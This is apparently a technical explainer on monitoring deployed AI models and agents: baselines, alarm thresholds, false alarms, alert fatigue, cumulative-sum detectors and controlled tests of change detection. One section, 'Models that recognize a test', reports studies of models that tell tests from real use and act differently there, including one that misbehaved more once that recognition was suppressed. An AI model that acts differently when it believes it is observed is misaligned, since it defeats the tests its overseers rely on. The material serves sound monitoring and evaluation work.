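1. Freeze the detector's settings. These include what it measures, how often it samples, its alert thresholds, the version of any judge model, and the *aggregation window*, the period over which it combines results. Any change starts a new series of tests.
2. Declare which signal will count as a detection, and how to tell that the fault caused it.
3. Draw requests from the same population throughout the series, and send them at a constant rate within each trial. Prevent the system from reusing stored answers, which would hide a fault.
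4. Record a baseline at each request rate, for at least ten aggregation windows and at least 300 seconds. Note the mean and standard deviation of every measure that the faults will affect.
5. Introduce one fault and confirm that its size is within 10% of the intended size. Wait for a detection or a preset time limit, then remove the fault and let the readings settle. Make at least 20 trials for each combination of fault and conditions.
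6. Run the system without faults for at least as long as it ran with them, and count the false alarms.

The report then has to give the detector's settings, where in the system it takes readings, and the baseline's mean and standard deviation. It also has to give the type and size of the fault, whether it began suddenly or gradually, the request rate, and how the tester handled stored answers. The results include the number of trials, the number of missed faults, the detection times, and the false alarms with the period over which they occurred. Gaikwad sets no pass mark and forbids comparisons between results from different systems, requests or loads.

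Fixing the settings and the signal in advance, like fixing the number of runs, keeps the tester from choosing a favorable rule later. The five-minute minimum for the baseline is a weaker rule. It may be enough for a chatbot that answers many short requests per second, but it would rarely cover even one complete run of an agent like Claude Fable 5.2, which averaged 44 minutes per task. Ten windows also give only a rough standard deviation, and a short recording on a weekday morning leaves out nights and weekends.

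### Shifts smaller than two standard deviations

Gaikwad writes that a fault smaller than twice the baseline standard deviation "is not distinguishable from baseline variation". That is a reasonable warning about a single window, but it is wrong for a change that lasts for many windows.

Suppose an agent normally fails 10% of its runs and each window contains 100 runs. The standard deviation between windows is 3 points, so the rule would set the limit at 6 points from the baseline. If the failure rate rises to 13%, a single window with 13 failures will look ordinary. But the average of 25 independent windows has a standard error of only 0.6 points, and a 3-point rise is five times that. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation with 80% probability takes about eight windows (2.80²), and detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 32.

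These figures assume that the tester knows the baseline average exactly. If that average comes from ten windows, its standard error is about 0.32 standard deviations. The tester could then reliably detect only shifts of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, even with unlimited later windows. A longer baseline lowers this limit.

Factories have used this principle for decades. According to JMP's *Cumulative Sum Control Charts*, charts that judge each sample separately are good at detecting shifts of two or three standard deviations but less effective for a shift of one. A cumulative sum chart adds up the deviations from a target value, so small deviations in the same direction accumulate. For normally distributed readings, a chart that judges each window separately and raises an alarm at three standard deviations takes an average of 44 windows to detect a one-standard-deviation shift. A common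 cumulative sum design with a similar rate of false alarms takes about ten.

Gaikwad allows trials with faults below the limit but stops the search for the smallest detectable fault at that limit. A detector that finds shifts as small as 0.5 standard deviations would therefore get the same result, "below the floor", as one that finds only shifts of 1.9 standard deviations or more.

All this requires independent windows, just as the earlier formulas required independent runs. Sixty one-minute windows from the same busy hour would not qualify.

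### How a baseline goes wrong

A fault that is already present when recording starts becomes part of the baseline. One that begins halfway through can distort the baseline more, because it also inflates the standard deviation. Suppose an agent's failure rate jumps from 5% to 20% midway through the recording, with 100 runs per window. Without the fault, the baseline would average 5% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so an alarm set at two standard deviations above the average would trigger above 9.4%. With the fault, the baseline averages 12.5% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which raises the alarm threshold to about 29%. The fault could then continue at 20% without triggering the alarm. Plotting the windows in order would reveal the jump, but a fault present from the start can be found only by inspecting the runs.

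Changes in what users ask for can raise the failure rate even if the system stays the same. If an agent fails 5% of simple requests and 30% of hard ones, and a tenth of requests are hard, its overall failure rate is 7.5%. If the share of hard requests rises to three tenths, the rate rises to 12.5%. An operator can distinguish a change in requests from a change in the system by comparing each kind of request with its own baseline, or by regularly rerunning a fixed set of requests. The fixed set can't replace monitoring of real use, because it won't reveal failures on kinds of request it doesn't contain.

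Model updates can make a baseline obsolete without the operator's knowledge. Chauvin and colleagues flagged 37 suspected changes in a little over four months, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be stable. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. The true number of changes is therefore unknown.

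An agent that rewrites its own instructions or keeps lessons from earlier work may have no stable baseline. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change the agent retains as a repair, giving it its own version number, and then running new tests. This would be practical for an agent that is updated weekly, but much less so for one that adds to its memory after every task.

### Models that recognize a test

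A baseline from a test environment describes normal use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. The experiment measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result.

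Evidence on behavior is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers and found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of those tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

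*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of open models, or removed them. These edits had at most small effects on the models' answers. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which similar edits changed how often models took covert actions. The two experiments studied different models and behaviors, so both results may be right.

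Recognizing a test may affect a model's behavior even when editing its reasoning has little effect. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (labels stating what kind of data the code expects) more often in tests than in real use. In one model, a gap of 7 points between test-like and real settings remained after they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning. In another, the gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained these models to behave differently in tests, the experiment shows that such a gap can exist without any mention of a test, but not how common it is.

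Kaplan's questions also looked like tests. The most test-like ones showed no less drift than the others, but Kaplan does not rule out an effect. An operator can reduce the problem by recording the baseline from real use, though users' requests vary and most have no known correct answer.

### Different, worse and unsafe

An alarm based on any of these references shows only that the results are different. Someone must specify what the system is for before the results can be called worse, and what harm it could do before it can be called unsafe. A system can be unsafe even if it hasn't changed.

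These distinctions mattered in a 2023 dispute over whether ChatGPT was getting worse. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Many users already believed the model was declining, and some news reports treated the paper as proof. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, which would mean that their standard had changed rather than the model.

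The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within a week in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behavior had changed, but that the paper gave no evidence that the model had become less capable.

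Chen and colleagues' revised test uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still falls, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This drop may not reflect the loss of a real skill, because the result depends on the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, but the revised test draws composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score 84%. The March version may have done little more than apply this rule.

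In the code tests, whether GPT-4 got worse depends on how its answers were used. The share of answers that ran as they were and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. With only 50 problems, that rise could be due to chance, but it is not evidence of a decline. A program that ran the answers directly would still have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and note that users gain little from a capability that their existing prompts no longer bring out.

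The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion-poll questions differently from the March version. Chance does not explain the difference, because asking the same questions twice changed only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's. The questions have no correct answers, so the comparison can't show which version is preferable.

To test safety, Chen and colleagues asked the models 100 questions that they were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, an improvement by that standard. With a jailbreak prompt added, GPT-3.5 answered all 100 in March and 96 in June. A monitor that used March as its baseline would have detected little change in GPT-3.5's jailbreak results.

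## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms against missed anomalies

When a monitor compares a new run with the baseline, it usually produces an *anomaly score*, a number that is higher for more unusual behavior. The operator has to choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms.

Suppose normal runs have an average score of 50 and anomalous runs an average of 87, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two kinds of run perfectly. The table shows how four thresholds would perform on 100,000 runs, of which 100 are anomalous.

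| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99.7% | 15.9% | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 70.5 | 95% | 2.0% | about 2,000 | 4.5% |
| 80 | 76% | 0.135% | 135 | 36% |
| 90 | 38% | 0.003% | 3 | 92% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of anomalous runs that trigger an alert, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal runs that trigger one, and *precision* is the share of alerts that come from anomalous runs. Raising the threshold from 70.5 to 80 removes 93% of the false alarms, but the monitor then misses 24 anomalies instead of 5.

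### The ROC curve

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from 0% on both axes, where the monitor flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. If the monitor flagged runs at random, the curve would follow the diagonal. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For the detector above, it is 99.6%.

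The area under the ROC curve summarizes all thresholds at once, so an operator can't use it to choose one. It can also hide large differences between detectors. For example, detector A might score 90% of anomalous runs above every normal run, while its scores for the other 10% have the same distribution as its scores for normal runs. Detector B's scores for anomalous runs might have the same distribution as its scores for the top tenth of normal runs. Both have an area of 95%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, A catches 90% of the anomalies and B catches 1%. At 10%, A catches 91% and B catches all of them.

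### Why most alerts are false when anomalies are rare

With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the monitor in the first table raises 95 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones, so only one alert in 22 is real. The monitor still classifies 98% of runs correctly, but one that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% correctly. As with the error-prone judge described earlier, false alarms outnumber true alerts because there are 999 normal runs for every anomalous one.

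Some writers use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is 95.5% in this example, not 2%. *Cry Wolf* (2020), a paper on how security analysts handle alerts, reports that intrusion detectors often have false-alarm rates above 95%. That figure must be a share of alerts, because a detector that flagged 95% of normal activity would be useless.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to software that detects computer intrusions. In its example, a small network logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. Even if the software detects both, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alerts are real. For two thirds of alerts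 to be real, the rate has to be 1 in 100,000.

The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results. The detectors that looked for unusual behavior had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, though Axelsson doubted that test results would carry over to real networks.

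The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on several assumptions. Axelsson calls the base rate subjective, and also assumes a single security officer who has other duties and would lose faith in the software if about half its alerts were false. The calculation treats all intrusions as one kind and each as a single event, but an intruder who left traces in many events would give the software more chances to detect the intrusion.

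For AI agents, the false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool call or per run. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per tool call, an agent that makes 40 calls per run would set off a false alarm in 3.9% of its runs.

False alarms remain a problem. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), only about 0.01% of daily alerts in one large security operation were linked to true attacks.

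If one run in 1,000 is anomalous, half the alerts will be real only when the false-alarm rate is about a thousandth of the sensitivity. The example detector reaches this ratio at a threshold of about 82, where it misses 31% of anomalies. A second check on the flagged runs can improve precision while missing fewer anomalies than raising the threshold would. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for groups of AI agents that passes suspicious runs to a language model, which can label them benign. If such a check kept 90% of real alerts and dismissed 95% of false ones, the 95 real and 2,000 false alerts would become about 86 and 100. The second check must use different evidence from the first, because a model that flags the same harmless features would confirm the false alarms.

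### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

An operator who can put a price on both kinds of error can calculate the best threshold. Let p be the probability that a run with a given score is anomalous, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed anomaly. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_M. The alert is cheaper when

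p > C_F/(C_F + C_M)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If reviewing a false alarm costs $10 and missing an anomaly costs $1,000, the operator should review any run with more than about a 1% chance of being anomalous, so even an alert that is 98% likely to be false is worth reviewing.

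The probability p depends on the base rate π, the share of all runs that are anomalous. Let L be the number of times more likely a given score is for an anomalous run than for a normal one. By Bayes' rule, p/(1 − p) = L × π/(1 − π), so the monitor should raise an alert when

L > (1 − π)/π × C_F/C_M

For the two bell curves above, L = exp(0.37 × (score − 68.5)), where 68.5 is the midpoint between their averages. Solving for the score gives

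threshold = 68.5 + 2.7 × ln[(1 − π)/π × C_F/C_M]

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and $10 per false alarm, the best thresholds are:

| Cost of a missed anomaly | Threshold | Anomalies caught, of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 87.2 | 49 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 74.7 | 89 | about 670 |
| $100,000 | 62.3 | 99 | about 11,000 |

The base rate and the harm from each type of error affect the threshold only through their combined ratio, as Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) also note. If anomalies become ten times rarer, the threshold should rise by about as much as if each miss became ten times less harmful.

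Both costs have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticizes a loan dataset that assigns no cost to turning away a bad customer but a cost of 1 to turning away a good one, although the bank's cash is the same either way. For a monitor, a review costs $10 whether or not the alert is real, so C_M should be the loss an alert prevents minus the $10.

A detector's reported probabilities also need adjusting if anomalies were more or less common in its training data than they are in use. Developers often train on balanced data, in which half the examples are anomalous. A reported probability of 90% then corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 runs in use is anomalous, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. This conversion, which Elkan proves, assumes that only the proportion of anomalies has changed, not what they look like.

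### When a miss can't be undone

When a miss is very expensive, the formula gives a threshold that produces many false alarms. If missing an anomaly costs $10 million, the best threshold is 49.8, and the monitor should flag half of all normal runs. This can be a sensible policy for an agent that might delete the only copy of a database or publish private records, because the harm cannot be undone and a false alarm wastes only a few minutes.

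However, the formula assumes that reviewers recognize every real alert, however many false ones surround it. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70.5 raises the number of real alerts from 76 to 95, but it also raises the total from about 210 to 2,100. If reviewers recognize every real alert at 80 but overlook more than a fifth of them at 70.5, they will find fewer anomalies at the lower threshold.

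Limited time can have the same effect, but sorting the alerts by score reduces it. Reviewers who can check only 500 of the 2,100 alerts would find about 23 anomalies if they chose at random, and about 86 if they started with the highest scores. An operator can also reserve the lowest threshold for irreversible actions, and have the monitor pause the agent before such an action until someone approves it.

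### Measured evidence on alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is people's tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving too many. Axelsson found no experiments on it in intrusion detection and relied on studies of industrial plants, which suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Two decades later, *Cry Wolf* found few quantitative experiments on security analysts. Most measurements of alert fatigue come from hospitals and clinics.

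Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analyzed about 1.3 million reminders for care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug warnings, that software showed to 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

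The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference. Acceptance of six new reminders also didn't fall steadily after their introduction, as it would if people became used to them. The results therefore suggest that the problem was the number of alerts and their repetition, rather than overwork or familiarity. But this was not an experiment, and clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. A lower acceptance rate also doesn't prove that clinicians missed anything important, because ignoring a redundant reminder may be correct.

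Other studies give conflicting evidence about the cause. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. They also cite a study in which the response rate for one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like an effect of growing familiarity.

*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research on bedside monitors in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms were false and intensive care nurses handled 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* mentions 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. These deaths show that the danger is real, but the figure has no denominator and doesn't separate alarm fatigue from other causes, such as faulty equipment. Of the 48 studies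 of alerts reviewed in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed, and some hospital staff had switched the alarms off.

Security teams can also silence alerts by adding exceptions to their detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. Each one may remove a real nuisance, but an attack that matches it will then raise no alert. Attackers can also exploit alert fatigue. Gaikwad warns that an adversary can use a monitor's published false-alarm rate to work out how much noise would exhaust the people watching it.

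None of these studies measured people reviewing AI agents, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the findings give an operator good reason to remove repeated alerts before raising the threshold, since duplicates add to the load without adding information. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* also lists tiered alerts, which interrupt people only for the most serious cases and have proved feasible in single-site studies.

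### Repeated tests

The alarm threshold for a monitor that compares batches of runs with the baseline also involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed anomalies, and false alarms accumulate because the test is repeated indefinitely. At the 5% significance level, an hourly test gives an average of 8,760 × 0.05 = 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged system. Testing 20 measures separately, such as cost, speed and refusals, would raise the total to 8,760.

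Testing less often only slows the accumulation of false alarms. Glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics package, warns against computing a new confidence interval every week to check how often a chatbot invents facts. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. The tutorial instead recommends a confidence sequence, the tool for repeated checking described earlier.

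The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, each hourly test must use a level of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0006%. If the readings are normally distributed, the alarm threshold for a rise in failures moves from 1.64 to 4.39 standard deviations above the baseline. The chance of detecting a three-standard-deviation rise in any one hour drops from 91% to 8%. A lasting fault of that size would take about 12 hours to detect on average, which may be acceptable, but a one-standard-deviation rise would take about four months.

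*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* found the same trade-off in tests of five methods for detecting changes in data. The correction reduced false alarms but often made the methods miss real changes. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring product, explains that the correction can also be stricter than intended, because the real false-alarm rate falls below the target when the tests are related. If 20 measures always moved together, testing each at 0.25% would give an overall false-alarm rate of 0.25%, not the intended 5%.

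The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the alerts, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The operator sorts the p-values (the probabilities of results at least as extreme if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a limit of k/m × 5%, where m is the number of tests. The operator then raises an alert for every test up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its limit. Suppose the three smallest p-values among 20 measures are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for those three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so all three raise alerts. Bonferroni would use 0.0025 for every test and flag only the first. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of related ones.

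### Cumulative sums

Both corrections judge each hour separately. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) detector instead adds up small deviations, as in the factory charts described earlier. For readings x with a normal average μ and standard deviation σ, it updates a running total S after each reading:

S = max(0, previous S + x − μ − kσ)

The allowance kσ keeps ordinary variation from building up in S, and the max resets S to zero whenever it would become negative. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds hσ. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, recommends setting k to half the size, in standard deviations, of the shift the operator wants to detect quickly.

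Consider an agent that normally fails 10 runs in every 100, with a standard deviation of 3. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the detector subtracts 11.5 from each count and raises an alarm above 15. In this series, the failure rate rises after the fourth batch:

| Batch | Failures in 100 runs | Failures − 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
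| 4 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 16 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 3.5 | 16 (alarm) |

No single batch comes near 19 failures, the usual three-standard-deviation limit, but the detector raises an alarm on the sixth batch after the change.

Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For normally distributed readings, k = 0.5 and a detector that watches only for rises, the approximate averages are:

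| h | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a one-standard-deviation rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12.4 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16.4 |

Raising the threshold h by 1 adds two readings to the detection time but multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7. With hourly readings, h = 8 gives roughly one false alarm every two years. Setting h to about 10 gives one false alarm in 20 years, the same rate as the Bonferroni-corrected hourly test, but detects a one-standard-deviation rise in about 21 hours, where that test takes four months.

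The advantage disappears for large, sudden faults. For a shift of four standard deviations, a chart that judges each reading separately takes an average of 1.2 readings, and a CUSUM with h = 5 takes 2.0. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* therefore suggests running both. It also describes a *head start*, in which the total begins at half the alarm limit after a repair, in case the repair did not work. This cuts the time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, and the time between false alarms from 465 to 430. (These figures are for a detector that watches for both rises and falls, which doubles the false alarms.)

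AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a public service that combines a slow and a fast detector. For coding tests, the slow detector measures how far each day's median score falls below the running average, subtracts a tolerance of 0.01, and adds the result to a running total. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.30. If scores run from 0 to 1, a lasting 5-point drop (0.05) adds at most 0.04 a day, so it takes at least eight days to detect. The fast detector runs two fixed problems every hour and raises an alarm only if the p-value is below 0.01 and the score has dropped by at least 12 points, so a tiny change doesn't trigger it even when statistically significant.

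An imprecise baseline can make false alarms more frequent than the table suggests. If the recorded average is 0.32 standard deviations too low, a typical error for a baseline of ten readings, a detector with h = 5 will raise a false alarm about every 90 readings instead of every 930. Pan and colleagues also warn about readings that depend on one another in live systems, and these can cause false alarms too. For example, a slow server that causes more failures for several hours can push the total over the limit even though the agent hasn't changed.

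Operators therefore need to measure false alarms on their own system. Gaikwad requires any published detection time to be accompanied by the false-alarm rate for the same settings and load, but the procedure's minimum fault-free test can be too short. If 20 faults lasted ten hourly readings each, the fault-free test would need only 200 readings. By the rule of three, seeing no false alarms in 200 independent readings would still be compatible with about 130 false alarms a year.

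## Controlled tests of methods that detect a change or an anomaly

When a detector raises an alert on a live system, the operator often can't tell whether anything went wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering a model or sabotaging a run themselves, then counting how often the detector raises an alert. Running the same detector on unaltered systems gives its false-alarm rate.

### Has accuracy fallen?

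Companies often make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer digits, which is called *quantization*. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, tested whether this and other changes made open models less accurate. One change to Llama-3.1 8B affected the model's cache, where it keeps intermediate results for text it has already read. The altered version used 8-bit numbers there instead of 16-bit ones. Both versions answered the same 25,282 questions from six benchmarks:

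| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| **Original wrong** | 1,042 | 13,512 |

Accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%, a loss of 0.79 points. Kübler and colleagues use a version of *McNemar's test* (1947) to judge whether chance could explain the loss. The test excludes the 22,999 questions on which the two versions agree, because they don't show which version is better. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the 2,283 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin toss. In fact, 1,241 favored the original, and the probability of at least 1,241 heads in 2,283 tosses is about 1 in 59,000. The test is *exact* because it uses the binomial distribution directly, and *one-sided* because it tests only for a loss.

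Treating the two scores as independent would have hidden this loss. The standard error of the difference would be 0.44 points, and the 95% interval would run from a loss of 1.65 points to a gain of 0.07. Pairing the answers by question reduces the standard error to 0.19 points and narrows the interval to a loss of between 0.42 and 1.16 points. For Llama-3.3 70B, the same change to the cache lowered the score by 0.29 points, and pairing reduces the standard error even more, from 0.49 points to 0.14.

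The table shows some of the other comparisons. The p-values come from pooling all the benchmarks.

| Altered version | Change in accuracy (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, same command run again | +0.02 | 163 | 168 | 0.63 |
| 8B, different type of chip | +0.14 | 327 | 363 | 0.92 |
| 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | +0.04 | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | −0.79 | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.00002 |
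| 8B, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 1,816 | 1,378 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | −0.29 | 453 | 395 | 0.025 |
| 70B, 8-bit model (w8a8) | −0.61 | 485 | 362 | 0.00001 |

The first two rows are theoretically lossless changes, which leave the model's calculations mathematically the same. Kübler and colleagues tried four of these, and rounding changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores each time. When they ran the same command again, 328 of the 331 changed scores were on mathematics problems. The test flagged none of the four changes. That alone is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a test with a 15% rate would pass all four about half the time. The binomial calculation and simulations with equally accurate models give stronger support for the intended 5% rate.

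The evidence for the 0.29-point loss is weaker than the paper suggests. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, so their rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time. One test pools all the questions, one uses the largest drop on a single benchmark, and one (Fisher's method) combines the benchmarks' p-values. For the 70B model with the 8-bit cache, the three p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and none would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. A real loss is more plausible because the same change clearly harmed the 8B model, but the comparison is worth repeating.

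A single comparison can also miss a loss this small. With as many disagreements as the 70B model had, the pooled test would detect a real 0.3-point loss about two thirds of the time. For the 8B model with the 8-bit cache, it would detect the same loss just under half the time, even with 5,000 more questions, because that model changed more answers and the extra disagreements add noise.

Repeated runs of the original model can reduce the number of questions the test needs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, at a temperature of 0.3. More than 5,000 questions had the same result in all ten runs. Removing questions like these cut the benchmark nearly in half but kept 89% of the disagreements caused by the 8-bit cache. The smaller set is useful only for comparing versions, since its scores no longer represent the full benchmark.

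The test can't identify the cause of a loss. The 70B model with 4-bit weights fell from 57.2% to 17.7%, but compression may not explain the whole drop. The loss was much less severe when the researchers checked some answers using different serving software, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

### Has anything changed?

The 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B in the third row of the table changed 2,201 scores without measurable loss of accuracy. Someone trying to reproduce an earlier experiment might still want to know about such a change. Log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor live services, is designed to detect it.

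A *log probability* is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token. Some services return these for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, along with the reply. The numbers vary slightly even if the model stays the same, so the method compares groups of readings with a *permutation test*:

1. Send the letter "x" ten times before the suspected change and ten times after it, requesting one token of output each time.
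2. Average each token's log probability within each group, and find the absolute difference between the two averages. Then average these differences over all the tokens.
3. Shuffle the 20 readings into two random groups of ten and repeat the calculation. Do this many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose one token's readings are −1.18, −1.20 and −1.22 before an update and −1.29, −1.30 and −1.31 after it. There are 20 ways to split six readings into two groups of three, and only the real split and its mirror image give a difference in means as large as 0.10. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, even though the groups don't overlap. With ten readings in each group and no overlap, the p-value would be 2/184,756, or about 0.00001.

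Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered models, made from five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some copies further on between 1 and 512 examples, removed some of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. Each original also went through 1,000 same-against-same comparisons. The researchers then compared their method with two alternatives:

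| Method | Area under the ROC curve (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

Gao and colleagues introduced *model equality testing*, which compares the text of two sets of replies to the same prompts. It measures whether replies from different sets differ more than replies from the same set. Chauvin and colleagues used 25 prompts and 50-token replies at temperature 1, so random sampling added a lot of variation that could hide a small change.

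Log-probability tracking clearly costs less, but its accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less clear because their intervals overlap. Both methods were tested on the same altered models, so a paired comparison would be the proper check. The area under the curve also depends on the mix of changes in the benchmark. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning, so a benchmark with more of it would give lower figures.

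The cost estimates assume GPT-4.1's prices and one reading per prompt each hour, while the accuracy figures come from tests with ten readings on each side. An operator spending $0.14 a year would need ten hours to collect that many new readings. Taking ten new readings every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, or about $3,300 with the algebra questions.

The main limitation is that many services don't return log probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognize the test prompt and give it a consistent answer. Some changes, such as a setting that makes replies shorter, don't affect the first token.

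### Near-ties as detectors

A later method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), uses only the text a model returns. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, rounding makes the model sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model returns only one of them.

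To find border inputs, the method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get differing answers. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and each later check takes three answers per prompt. If the model is unchanged and a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three will match a quarter of the time, so a check using one prompt would be unreliable. If the prompts are independent, all five will each get three matching answers in about one of every 1,000 checks.

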